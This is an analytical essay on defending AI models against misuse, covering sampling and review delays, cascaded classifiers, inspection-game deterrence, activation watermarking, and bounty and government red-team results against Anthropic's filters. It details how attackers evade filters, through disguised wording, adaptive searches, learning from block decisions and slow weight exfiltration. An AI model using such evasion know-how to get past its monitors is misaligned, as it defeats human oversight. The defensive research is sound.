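If an attacker sends v harmful messages a day and review takes d days, flags on the last v × d messages arrive too late to stop the project. The chance that the attacker finishes before the company acts is therefore

(1 − sr)^(n − vd)

An attacker who sends 50 messages at five a day has a 13 per cent chance of finishing undisturbed if review is immediate. The chance rises to 24 per cent with a three-day delay and 54 per cent with a week's delay. With a ten-day delay, the company can still identify the attacker, but too late to stop the project.

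An attacker who sends all 50 messages in one day finishes before even a one-day review. Spreading them out doesn't help, because the chance of detection under message sampling depends on the number of messages, not the rate, at least while the company keeps its records. Going slowly does help someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiding them in its ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such a thief has to leak the data slowly to avoid detection, and that after months or years the stolen model may no longer be worth having. Knowledge of how to make a weapon doesn't lose its value in that way.

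How much delay a company can accept in detecting misuse depends on the harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable interval between a violation and its detection the "critical time". It might be days for a biological project that needs weeks of questions, but it is close to zero for a request that produces a working cyberattack in one answer. In the second case, sampling for later review mainly helps identify the attacker.

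Automated monitors may not be the slow part of checking. Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first raised a flag, and counted the flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The best monitor flagged 93 per cent of the transcripts with decomposition attacks at some point, but its first flag was well timed in only about half of all such transcripts. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags give reviewers more time, but acting on them means acting against people who haven't yet done anything harmful.

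### Cascades with a random check

The recall of a cascade is the product of the recall of its stages. If the first stage sends on 95 per cent of harmful messages and the second recognises 98 per cent of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 per cent.

A badly tuned first stage can lose far more detections. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares a language model that audits an agent's behaviour throughout a run with one that runs only when a set of gate rules flags something suspicious. The auditor detected 81.5 per cent of unsafe runs without the gate and 37.0 per cent with an untuned gate. After both the gate rules and the auditor's instructions were tuned, it detected 72.8 per cent, and audits per run fell from 8.15 without the gate to 2.33. The share of safe runs wrongly flagged also fell, from 11.8 to 5.9 per cent. A company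 that can't afford to audit everything might well accept losing about a tenth of the detections if it needs less than a third of the audits.

Even a well-tuned cascade misses the same disguised messages every time. To address this, a company can also check a random sample of the messages that the first stage cleared as harmless. If the first stage misses 5 per cent of harmful messages and the company checks one in twenty of the cleared messages, overall recall rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But an attacker using such a disguise now risks being caught with each message, so the basic formula applies to him. If the extra check has 80 per cent recall on the disguised messages, his chance of sending 50 of them without being caught falls from 100 per cent to 13 per cent.

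A smaller sample would still catch most long projects. If the company checked 1 per cent of the cleared messages, the attacker would escape 45 per cent of the time after 100 messages and 9 per cent after 300. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the second stage already handles 5.5 per cent of traffic. At that rate, running it on a random 1 per cent of the rest would add about 17 per cent to its work, and a 5 per cent sample would nearly double it. The sample would also help the company estimate how much misuse it misses.

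All this depends on the extra check recognising misuse that the first stage misses. If the company trained both on similar examples, both may miss the same misuse, and the extra check would then find none of it, however large the random sample. A human expert or a differently built model would be a better check, even at a lower sampling rate.

### Deterring attackers

Some people won't try if they think the company is likely to catch them. Game theorists began studying this in the early 1960s, when the US government wanted to know how to verify arms-control treaties. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests, while the other side chooses when to cheat. Models of this kind are called inspection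 games.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state that obeys a treaty gains and loses nothing, one that cheats unnoticed gains G, and one that the inspector catches loses L. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, and a rational state will obey, when

p > G/(G + L)

Avenhaus also applies the idea to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger without a ticket saves €3 when nobody checks and pays €57 more than an honest passenger when caught. The threshold is 3/(3 + 57), so buying a ticket is cheaper on average if inspectors check more than 5 per cent of trips. Avenhaus says that Munich's actual figures roughly matched the theory, but the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when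 under the model they should cover all of it. Avenhaus explains this partly by the fact that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't really random for the people they were meant to catch.

If a filter checks a share s of messages and catches a fraction r of the harmful ones it checks, the probability p of detecting an attacker at least once in n harmful messages is 1 − (1 − sr)^n. Suppose an attacker would lose four times as much from detection as he would gain from success. He will then give up on a project if p is above 20 per cent. If each message has a 4 per cent chance of detection, he will give up on projects that need six messages or more, but not on those that need five. If he would lose only an account worth a twentieth of the gain, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent, and he will give up only on projects that need 75 messages or more.

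A poor checker limits what inspection can achieve. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspectors who check an offender and still miss the offence. If recall is 80 per cent, even checking every message won't deter someone who needs a single answer unless L is more than a quarter of G. Avenhaus shows that false alarms also weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished even when they behave well have less reason to do so.

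The threshold calculation treats the attacker's gain as all or nothing, but a real attacker keeps the answers he received before the company caught him. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) allows for this by letting the inspectee cheat several times and keep each reward. The last reward may be the largest, as when a series of thefts finally yields enough nuclear material for a bomb. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the inspector's best strategy depends only on the penalty for cheating relative to its reward and on how many inspections and periods remain. It doesn't depend on how much the inspectee has already taken, which the inspector usually doesn't know.

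Suppose an inspector can inspect only once in ten days, and the penalty for being caught cheating equals the reward for getting away with it. He should inspect on the first day with probability 1/11. If he hasn't inspected yet, he should do so on the second day with probability 1/10, on the third with probability 1/9, and so on. The inspection is then equally likely to fall on any of the first nine days. The inspectee can see the inspector arrive, so he can cheat without risk once the inspection is over.

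AI companies have an advantage because users can't see which messages a company checks. Avenhaus finds that a cheat does worse when he can't observe the inspections. Jin and colleagues recommend that an auditor choose what to check only after the provider has committed to its records, since checks made during the work can reveal the pattern of checking. A company that samples stored conversations does this automatically, although an attacker who is banned still learns that something he did was detected.

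An inspector can reveal how often it checks while keeping secret which cases it will check. In a version of the game that von Stengel takes from Michael Maschler's work of the 1960s, the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, and the inspectee then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. An AI company might likewise deter more people by publishing a credible sampling rate and keeping the selection secret. But an attacker who knew the rate and could guess the recall could work out how many questions he could ask before the risk of being caught became too high.

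A serious objection to all of these models is that some attackers don't fear detection. Someone who expects to die in an attack, works for a government that will protect him, or uses a stolen account has little to lose by being caught. As L approaches zero, G/(G + L) approaches 100 per cent, so only certain detection will deter such people. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume a rational provider who cheats for money, which is reasonable for a business with customers to keep but not for a terrorist group. Sampling is useful against such attackers only if it interrupts their project in time.

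Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes about the filter. A nervous novice may give up because he thinks the company reads every message, even if it checks only 1 per cent of them. Someone who is confident that his messages are disguised well enough to pass may carry on even if the company checks them all.

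## Laboratory tests of filters with unpredictable decisions

Random sampling doesn't help against a disguise that the checker never recognises. Researchers have therefore tried to make the checker's own decisions unpredictable.

### Secret keys and secret methods

An attacker can find such a disguise most easily if he has his own copy of the filter. Several filters are free to download, including Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the three used in the experiments of *CorrectGuard* (2026). An attacker can run one of these on his own computer and try as many wordings as he likes. Any wording that gets past his copy also gets past the same filter at a company, which sees none of his failed attempts.

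Keeping the filter private gives limited protection. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes how outsiders can train a close imitation of a hidden filter from its visible decisions.

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works but doesn't have the key. Methods are hard to keep secret because staff leave and companies publish descriptions of their systems. Replacing a leaked method also takes a lot of work, usually much more than replacing a key.

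A company that applied this principle to a misuse filter could publish the whole design without revealing which messages the filter will flag. An attacker could build a filter to the same design but would have to choose his own key, so a wording that gets past his filter might fail against the company's.

### How activation watermarking works

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) built and tested a filter with unpredictable decisions. It flags harmful answers without blocking them or alerting the user.

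A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, for each token it writes. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Aremu and colleagues use the secret key to pick a random direction in that space. They then train the model further so that its internal state points in that direction when it writes something harmful and in the opposite direction when it writes something harmless.

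The linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues also uses the model's internal state, but an ordinary probe detects signs of harm that are already there, so anyone with the same model can train a probe that detects much the same signs. A random direction doesn't depend on the model in this way, and two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to perpendicular, so an attacker who picks one learns very little about the company's.

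The filter measures how well the internal state h agrees with the secret direction w by their cosine similarity:

c = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

The cosine similarity c is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each token of a harmful answer, training minimises D − λac, which pushes c up. For a harmless answer it minimises D + λac, which pushes c down. D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of an unmodified copy, and including it limits the damage to the model's other abilities. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight a rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the answer, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on.

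To check an answer, the company averages c over all its tokens, with more weight on the later ones, and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold. Like a probe, the filter needs almost no extra computing. Changing the key takes more computing, because the company has to retrain the model. Retraining took about four hours on a single graphics processor for the small model in the study, but it would take much more computing for a leading commercial model.

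The attacker in the study knows the original model, the design of the filter and how the company draws its keys. He can send the deployed model as many messages as he likes and has unlimited computing power to build filters with keys of his own. He doesn't know the company's key and never finds out whether the company has flagged a message. He wins if the first harmful answer he gets goes unflagged.

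### Results

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. Aremu and colleagues compared the keyed filter with two free filters that read the text, Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They also compared it with ActProbe, a probe trained on the same data and model layers but without a key.

Four of the tests were non-adaptive, meaning the attacks took no account of the filter. Three of these disguised the requests using ready-made methods, and the fourth used an automated search that rewrote each request until the model complied. In the adaptive test, the search also selected for wordings that got past a filter the attacker had built for practice. The table shows the share of harmful answers each filter missed at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

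| Test | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | ActProbe | Keyed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Fictional setting | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translation | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search, non-adaptive | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| Automated search, adaptive | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The keyed filter had the lowest evasion rate in three of the four non-adaptive tests, but ActProbe clearly beat it on unusual spelling and encoding. In the adaptive test, 37 per cent of harmful answers escaped the keyed filter, compared with at least 79 per cent for each of the other filters. The 37 per cent figure is an average over different pairs of keys, with individual pairs ranging from 24 to 59 per cent.

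Oddly, the adaptive version of the automated search did much worse against the keyed filter than the non-adaptive version. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key doesn't carry over to another. This explains why practice with the wrong key might not help, but not why it would make the search do worse. An attacker who knows about the filter can still use the non-adaptive search, so its 68 per cent may be a better estimate of what he could achieve than the adaptive search's 37 per cent.

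The adaptive figures for the two free filters are probably too low as well. The attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, although he could have downloaded exact copies of both filters. With an exact copy, he could have discarded every wording that failed and reached 100 per cent. The keyed filter still performs better than ActProbe, but the attacker's success rates may be closer to 68 per cent against the keyed filter and 93 per cent against ActProbe.

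A more patient attacker could build several filters with different keys and keep only wordings that get past all of them. The researchers tried this with 1,000 candidates. Sixteen produced harmful answers that got past four filters, and six of those 16 (37.5 per cent) also got past a fifth. That rate is almost the same as after practice on a single key, although with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 18 to 61 per cent. The paper also gives the result as a success rate of 0.6 per cent, or six in 1,000. This understates the attack's strength, because the attacker can discard the other 984 candidates on his own computer and send only the 16.

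In another test, the attacker practised on a different model, Mistral-7B, and sent the resulting messages unchanged. Of the messages from the automated search, 31.7 per cent drew a harmful answer from the original Qwen model, and 0.5 per cent drew a harmful and unflagged answer from the model with the keyed filter. For translated requests, the share fell less, from 24.2 to 13.2 per cent. Some of the reduction may be due to the extra training rather than the flags, because the original model hadn't had that training.

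The training lowered the model's scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming. It also meant that a company could give each of its policies a separate secret direction and see which policy an answer violated. When the researchers had a model memorise the secrets of 20 invented people, in 80 per cent of cases the filter correctly identified whose secret an answer had revealed, compared with 5 per cent by chance. They didn't test whether the filter could tell biological misuse from cyber misuse.

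The study is weak evidence about requests for help with biological or cyber weapons. Its harmful requests came from general collections of unsafe prompts, where harmful and harmless answers are probably easier to tell apart than in virology or security testing. Automated systems carried out all the attacks and judged which answers were harmful. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only non-adaptive attacks on it. The study's false-positive rate of 1 per cent is ten times the rate Cunningham and colleagues used to compare most of their filters.

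### What a visible decision gives away

The assumption that the attacker gets no signal from the filter is realistic only if the filter flags answers silently. When a filter blocks messages, the user sees every decision and can learn from it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 using only whether each message was blocked. The attack needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's filter, on accounts exempt from bans.

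Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on what each response reveals. They propose the formula

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

where N is the minimum number of queries, ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, and I is the information, in bits, that each response gives him about whether the attack is working. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit. It carries much less if the answer is nearly always the same: if a filter blocks 99 messages in 100, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average.

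The formula can't be a strict minimum, because it would require about seven queries for a 1 per cent chance of failure even if a single response, carrying one bit, settled the matter for certain. The measurements are more convincing. Across seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also saw the scores from which the model chose each word, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. For attackers who adapted to the responses, halving the information roughly doubled the number of queries. These tests were on the models themselves, so the numbers may not apply to separate filters.

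### Fresh noise and fixed secrets

If a filter's decisions are visible, repeated attempts are much more likely to succeed when the filter makes a new random draw for each one. Suppose a filter has a 90 per cent chance of blocking a certain message. With a new draw each time, the chance that the message gets through at least once in N attempts is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10 per cent after one attempt, 65 per cent after ten and over 99 per cent after 50. If the filter reuses one secret draw, the chance stays at 10 per cent however often the attacker resends the message.

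*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of image classifiers that used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. When an attacker resubmitted each image repeatedly, the usual version misclassified more and more of the images at least once. A version that reused the same noise every time made no new mistakes, because its answers never changed.

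An attacker can also average out fresh noise. By sending each of two wordings 400 times, he could estimate how often each gets through, typically to within about 2.5 percentage points, and see which works better. With a fixed secret, he learns nothing more by sending the same wording again.

An attacker can still learn about a fixed key by varying the message and watching the filter's decisions. The company can change the key to make what he has learned less useful, but each new key gives blocked messages another chance. If the company changed its key every month, the message in the example would have a 72 per cent chance of getting through within a year. That is still much better for the company than fresh noise on every attempt, which would give the attacker the same twelve chances without having to wait for new keys.

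Fixing the noise can weaken a defence in other ways. Lucas and colleagues also attacked three randomised image defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Two were about as strong with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The third, which uses an image-generating model to clean up the picture, classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67 per cent with fixed noise. Alternating between just two noise patterns raised that to 83 per cent. The researchers left open how much keeping the fixed noise secret would help, a question the watermarking study examines for language models.

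### Earlier randomised defences

Randomised defences have often looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. One defence, which resized and padded each picture at random, came second in a 2017 competition. However, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that its designers hadn't tested it against attackers who knew about the transformations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to attack such defences by averaging over the random changes. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised defences tested.

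Randomised smoothing has a firmer basis because its designers proved that changes below a certain size almost never alter the majority vote. The proof is less useful for language because an attacker can reword a whole message without changing the request.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) brought the idea to language models by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each and combining the results. It cut the success rate of one attack, which relies on strings of odd characters, to below 1 per cent. Against another attack, which uses ordinary sentences, it only halved the success rate on two models, though it did much better on a third. The difference between the attacks makes sense, because changing a few characters can stop an odd string from working but rarely hides the meaning of a sentence.

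*SmoothLLM* reports an adaptive test in which attacks aimed at its defence were no stronger than ordinary ones. This may mean that the defence is good or that the adaptive attack was poor. The same doubt applies to the watermarking study, where the adaptive search did worse than the ordinary one. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which presents a more recent defence of the same family, also uses only one attack method in its adaptive test.

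Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that weak tests can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Four of the 12 were separate filters. An automated search got past three more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time, with the advantage of access to each filter's confidence score.

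Two of the defences relied on a secret, and both failed. They were meant to stop prompt injection, not misuse by the user, but their failure is relevant to keyed filters. One ran the model a second time with a hidden request in place of the user's, and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions again. An automated search given no information about this defence got past it 76 per cent of the time, by finding inputs that worked only with the user's real request. When given full details of the defence, the search succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

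A secret key is therefore little protection if some attacks work under every key. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some attacks still carried over from one key to another because some harmful answers produce only a weak signal under any key. Such answers would get past four keys as easily as one. Only 16 of the 1,000 candidates got past all four, so such answers must have been rare among them. A search designed to find them might turn up more.

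## Tests in which people attack the filters

Automated systems carried out all the attacks in the watermarking study. Companies also pay people to attack their filters, because a skilled person can work out why an attempt failed and try something new. Some of these tests ran for thousands of hours without a complete success, but in others experts got harmful answers within hours.

### The 2025 prototype

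*Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's first large exercise, a two-month bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) run through the security company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, a mix of academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers, and Anthropic told them how the system worked.

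Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for harmful detail was at least half the score of answers from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got all ten questions answered. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, it also told participants which of their answers had passed and let them try once more, help that a real attacker wouldn't get.

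None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no person answered more than six across all their reports. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of questions could have made the filter look noticeably better or worse.

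Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" of effort is at the low end of its estimate. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs and participants' own reports of their time.

The company then replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against the model with different safeguards in place. About 16 per cent drew a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards, and 14 per cent from one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5 per cent. Most of the attempts would therefore have failed even without a filter, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Dividing successes by all attempts thus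 makes the filter look more effective than it is. Dividing the 0.5 per cent by the 14 per cent that worked on the model with ordinary safety training gives an evasion rate of about 3.6 per cent for the filter.

This result may overstate or understate how well a usable filter would work. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, more than any company could accept in a real product. But the best reports mostly relied on innocent-sounding rewording and on very long answers that earned points through length. Anthropic concluded that participants had exploited the grading more than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

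One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it succeeded because a bug let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic didn't count it, which is right for a test of the classifier, but someone using a product with the same bug would still have received the text.

The paper also estimates how much partial success helps an attacker. It treats a weapons project as a series of steps and gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer on each, roughly what the best participant achieved. At that rate, an attacker would get detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step project only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent. If one jailbreak works on several steps, or if the attacker can find the missing answers in a textbook, partial success helps much more.

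### The public demonstration

Anthropic next built classifiers for chemical weapons that refused far fewer harmless requests. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader showed participants whether they had passed. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to clear them with a universal jailbreak.

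Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because its author had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for some questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods weren't general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

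The success rate depends on who counts as an attacker. Among the 339 people who passed at least one level, 1.2 per cent cleared all eight and 0.3 per cent found a universal jailbreak. Among all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration, 0.03 per cent cleared all eight. Anthropic calculates the rate from the smaller group, which spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. This seems fair because many of the others were probably just curious.

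The prototype may well have been stronger, given how much it refused, but the fact that nobody found a universal jailbreak for it is weak evidence of this. If each of its 183 active participants had also had a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one, the bounty would still have produced none 58 per cent of the time.

The demonstration also shows that a good record can end quickly. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they had put in about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day. With no successes by then, the usual upper bound on the success rate would have been about one per 880 hours. In the last two days, there was one success per 260 hours. By then, participants had learned from several days of feedback, and they were trying to win a cash prize. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered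 them and retrained the classifiers.

### The 2026 cascade

The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found against the 2025 design also made the model reason less well, because it had to disguise its answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way is using a much weaker model, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

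The team then ran bounties on four successive systems. Each bounty had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a maximum payment between $25,000 and $35,000. Answers had to meet the same pass mark as in 2025. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (more than five questions answered) and the number of attacks that got answers to all eight.

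| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Earlier cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours, the participants who attacked the production cascade found one method that got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, and none that got answers to all eight. The filter would have refused one query in 2,000, based on running it silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Holding up with so few refusals is an achievement, given that the 2025 prototype refused nearly half of all queries.

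It is less clear whether the production cascade is harder to break than its predecessors. Testers found one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries in the oldest system. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about 32 per cent of the time.

Attack times don't settle the question either. The four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk attacks on the earlier cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the single one on the production cascade took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system's quickest high-risk attack took as long. But the production cascade had only one such attack, so its quickest time is also its average, and an average of 30 hours is not unusual in this group.

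The conditions also changed between tests. For both cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their grading criteria for practice. It raised the maximum payment, added a bonus for answers with at least 75 per cent of the detail an unguarded model would give, and paid less for methods that worked on only a few questions. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks more likely, which strengthens the evidence for the cascades. But the lower payment gave participants less reason to report narrow methods, so the count of partial successes may be too low.

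The queries came at nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one idea. Hours spent are therefore a better measure of effort than the number of queries, although estimates based on server logs may miss time people spent planning away from the system.

### What government experts found

The most discouraging results come from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff specialise in this work and often get better access than bounty participants. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested.

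The same source contains the best evidence that filters have improved. It compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The older system took roughly ten minutes and the newer one seven hours, about 40 times as long. The better safeguards delayed the expert, but the resulting attacks worked about equally well.

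An attack that takes seven hours instead of ten minutes is much slower, but someone can still finish it in a working day. The figure also comes from only two systems. The institute warns that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of request, and that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. People might still get past filters against other kinds of misuse in minutes.

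The institute measured how often the model complied, but not whether its answers were correct or usable by a novice. It may therefore have counted some answers as successes that Anthropic's graders would have rejected for lack of detail.

### Cyber filters on Fable 5

Tests of cyber filters have to work differently, because an attacker usually wants the model to carry out a long series of actions, not just answer questions. Anthropic (2026) describes such tests in the system card for Fable 5, which has a cascade much like the one that Cunningham and colleagues built. Anthropic wrote realistic tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware, and chose ones that its older models could usually complete, so an attacker's failure was probably due to the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill.

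Anthropic said it expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and that it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. A universal jailbreak here means a single method that works on most or all of the tasks.

Gray Swan ran a public bounty and a private one. By 5 June 2026 the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks each succeeded on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones with legitimate uses. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

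Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeats Anthropic's launch claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, including a first-stage probe trained separately for that model. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself, and its 2,000 submissions are too few to tell us much. At the public bounty's rate of one success per 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success among them would have been about 4 per cent.

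The rules also made the attackers' work harder. Attackers had to use Gray Swan's website, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker had neither restriction and could take up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5 per cent of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. That is a large improvement, but the rate on Fable 5 is still far above the bounty's success rate per attempt. This is partly because the two rates use different units, as one run of the automated attacker may contain hundreds of messages.

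Specialists got further than the bounty participants:

- The AI Security Institute tested the filters in their final form. Within a few hours its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long ones before the release.
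- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It already had a method for an earlier version of the filters, and adapting it took five days. The company also broke several simpler tasks, but none of its methods worked across the whole set.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task using established techniques, without success. It noticed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of the work once enough pieces had appeared, not just to risky words.
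- ALICE, another outside tester, found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

Anthropic also quotes an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests and found that Fable 5 complied with none of them. The institute needed only hours to get answers to similar requests, so the partner's result is mainly evidence that the filter recognises publicly known techniques. The institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other systems based on how long this took, because its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks and had little time.

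A filter has many chances to detect misuse during a long task, but it may do so late. When Anthropic tested exploit-writing ability without trying to disguise the misuse, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. By then the model could have done some useful work, although much less than in the 300 turns allowed per run.

These exercises make it hard to tell whether biological, chemical or cyber filters are strongest. The bounties of 2025 and 2026 pooled questions about several kinds of weapon, the public demonstration covered only chemical ones, and the institute's timed comparison covered only biological misuse. The biology and chemistry experts Anthropic engaged for Fable 5 used a version without safeguards to find out how much the model could help, so their results don't measure how hard its biology filter is to get past.

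Cyber attackers can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and these tests reproduce that advantage well because bounty participants can read the grader's verdict. Someone asking about a pathogen has no such quick check, so a bounty with immediate feedback probably overstates what a biological attacker would achieve.

### How "no universal jailbreak" and "every system broken" can both be true

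Suppose that one in every hundred people who enter bounties can break a certain filter, and that it would take such a person 40 hours. If 100 people spend ten hours each on a bounty, they work 1,000 hours in total and find nothing, because nobody works for long enough. If 25 people spend 40 hours each, the total is the same, and there is still a 78 per cent chance that none of them can break the filter. A government institute that employs one person who can, and lets her finish, will break it within a week. The institute and the organisation running the bounty can therefore honestly report different results for the same filter.

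Something similar happened in Cunningham and colleagues' study, where the earlier cascade held against the bounty participants but not against outside experts. Access can matter as much as skill. For example, the institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers relied on accounts that were exempt from bans.

A bounty usually ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has succeeded, but a specialist who is close to a jailbreak has every reason to continue. A report from specialists that "every system was broken" therefore shows only that a jailbreak is possible with enough effort, which could mean ten minutes or three months. The time to a jailbreak is more informative than whether anyone succeeded, provided we also know who was attacking and with what tools.

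Tests define a universal attack differently, so the same attack could count as universal in one and not in another. In the 2026 bounties, an attack that got full answers to seven of eight questions was not universal. The institute counts a technique as universal if it overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and it measures compliance without judging whether the answers are correct. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak after Fable 5's launch, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

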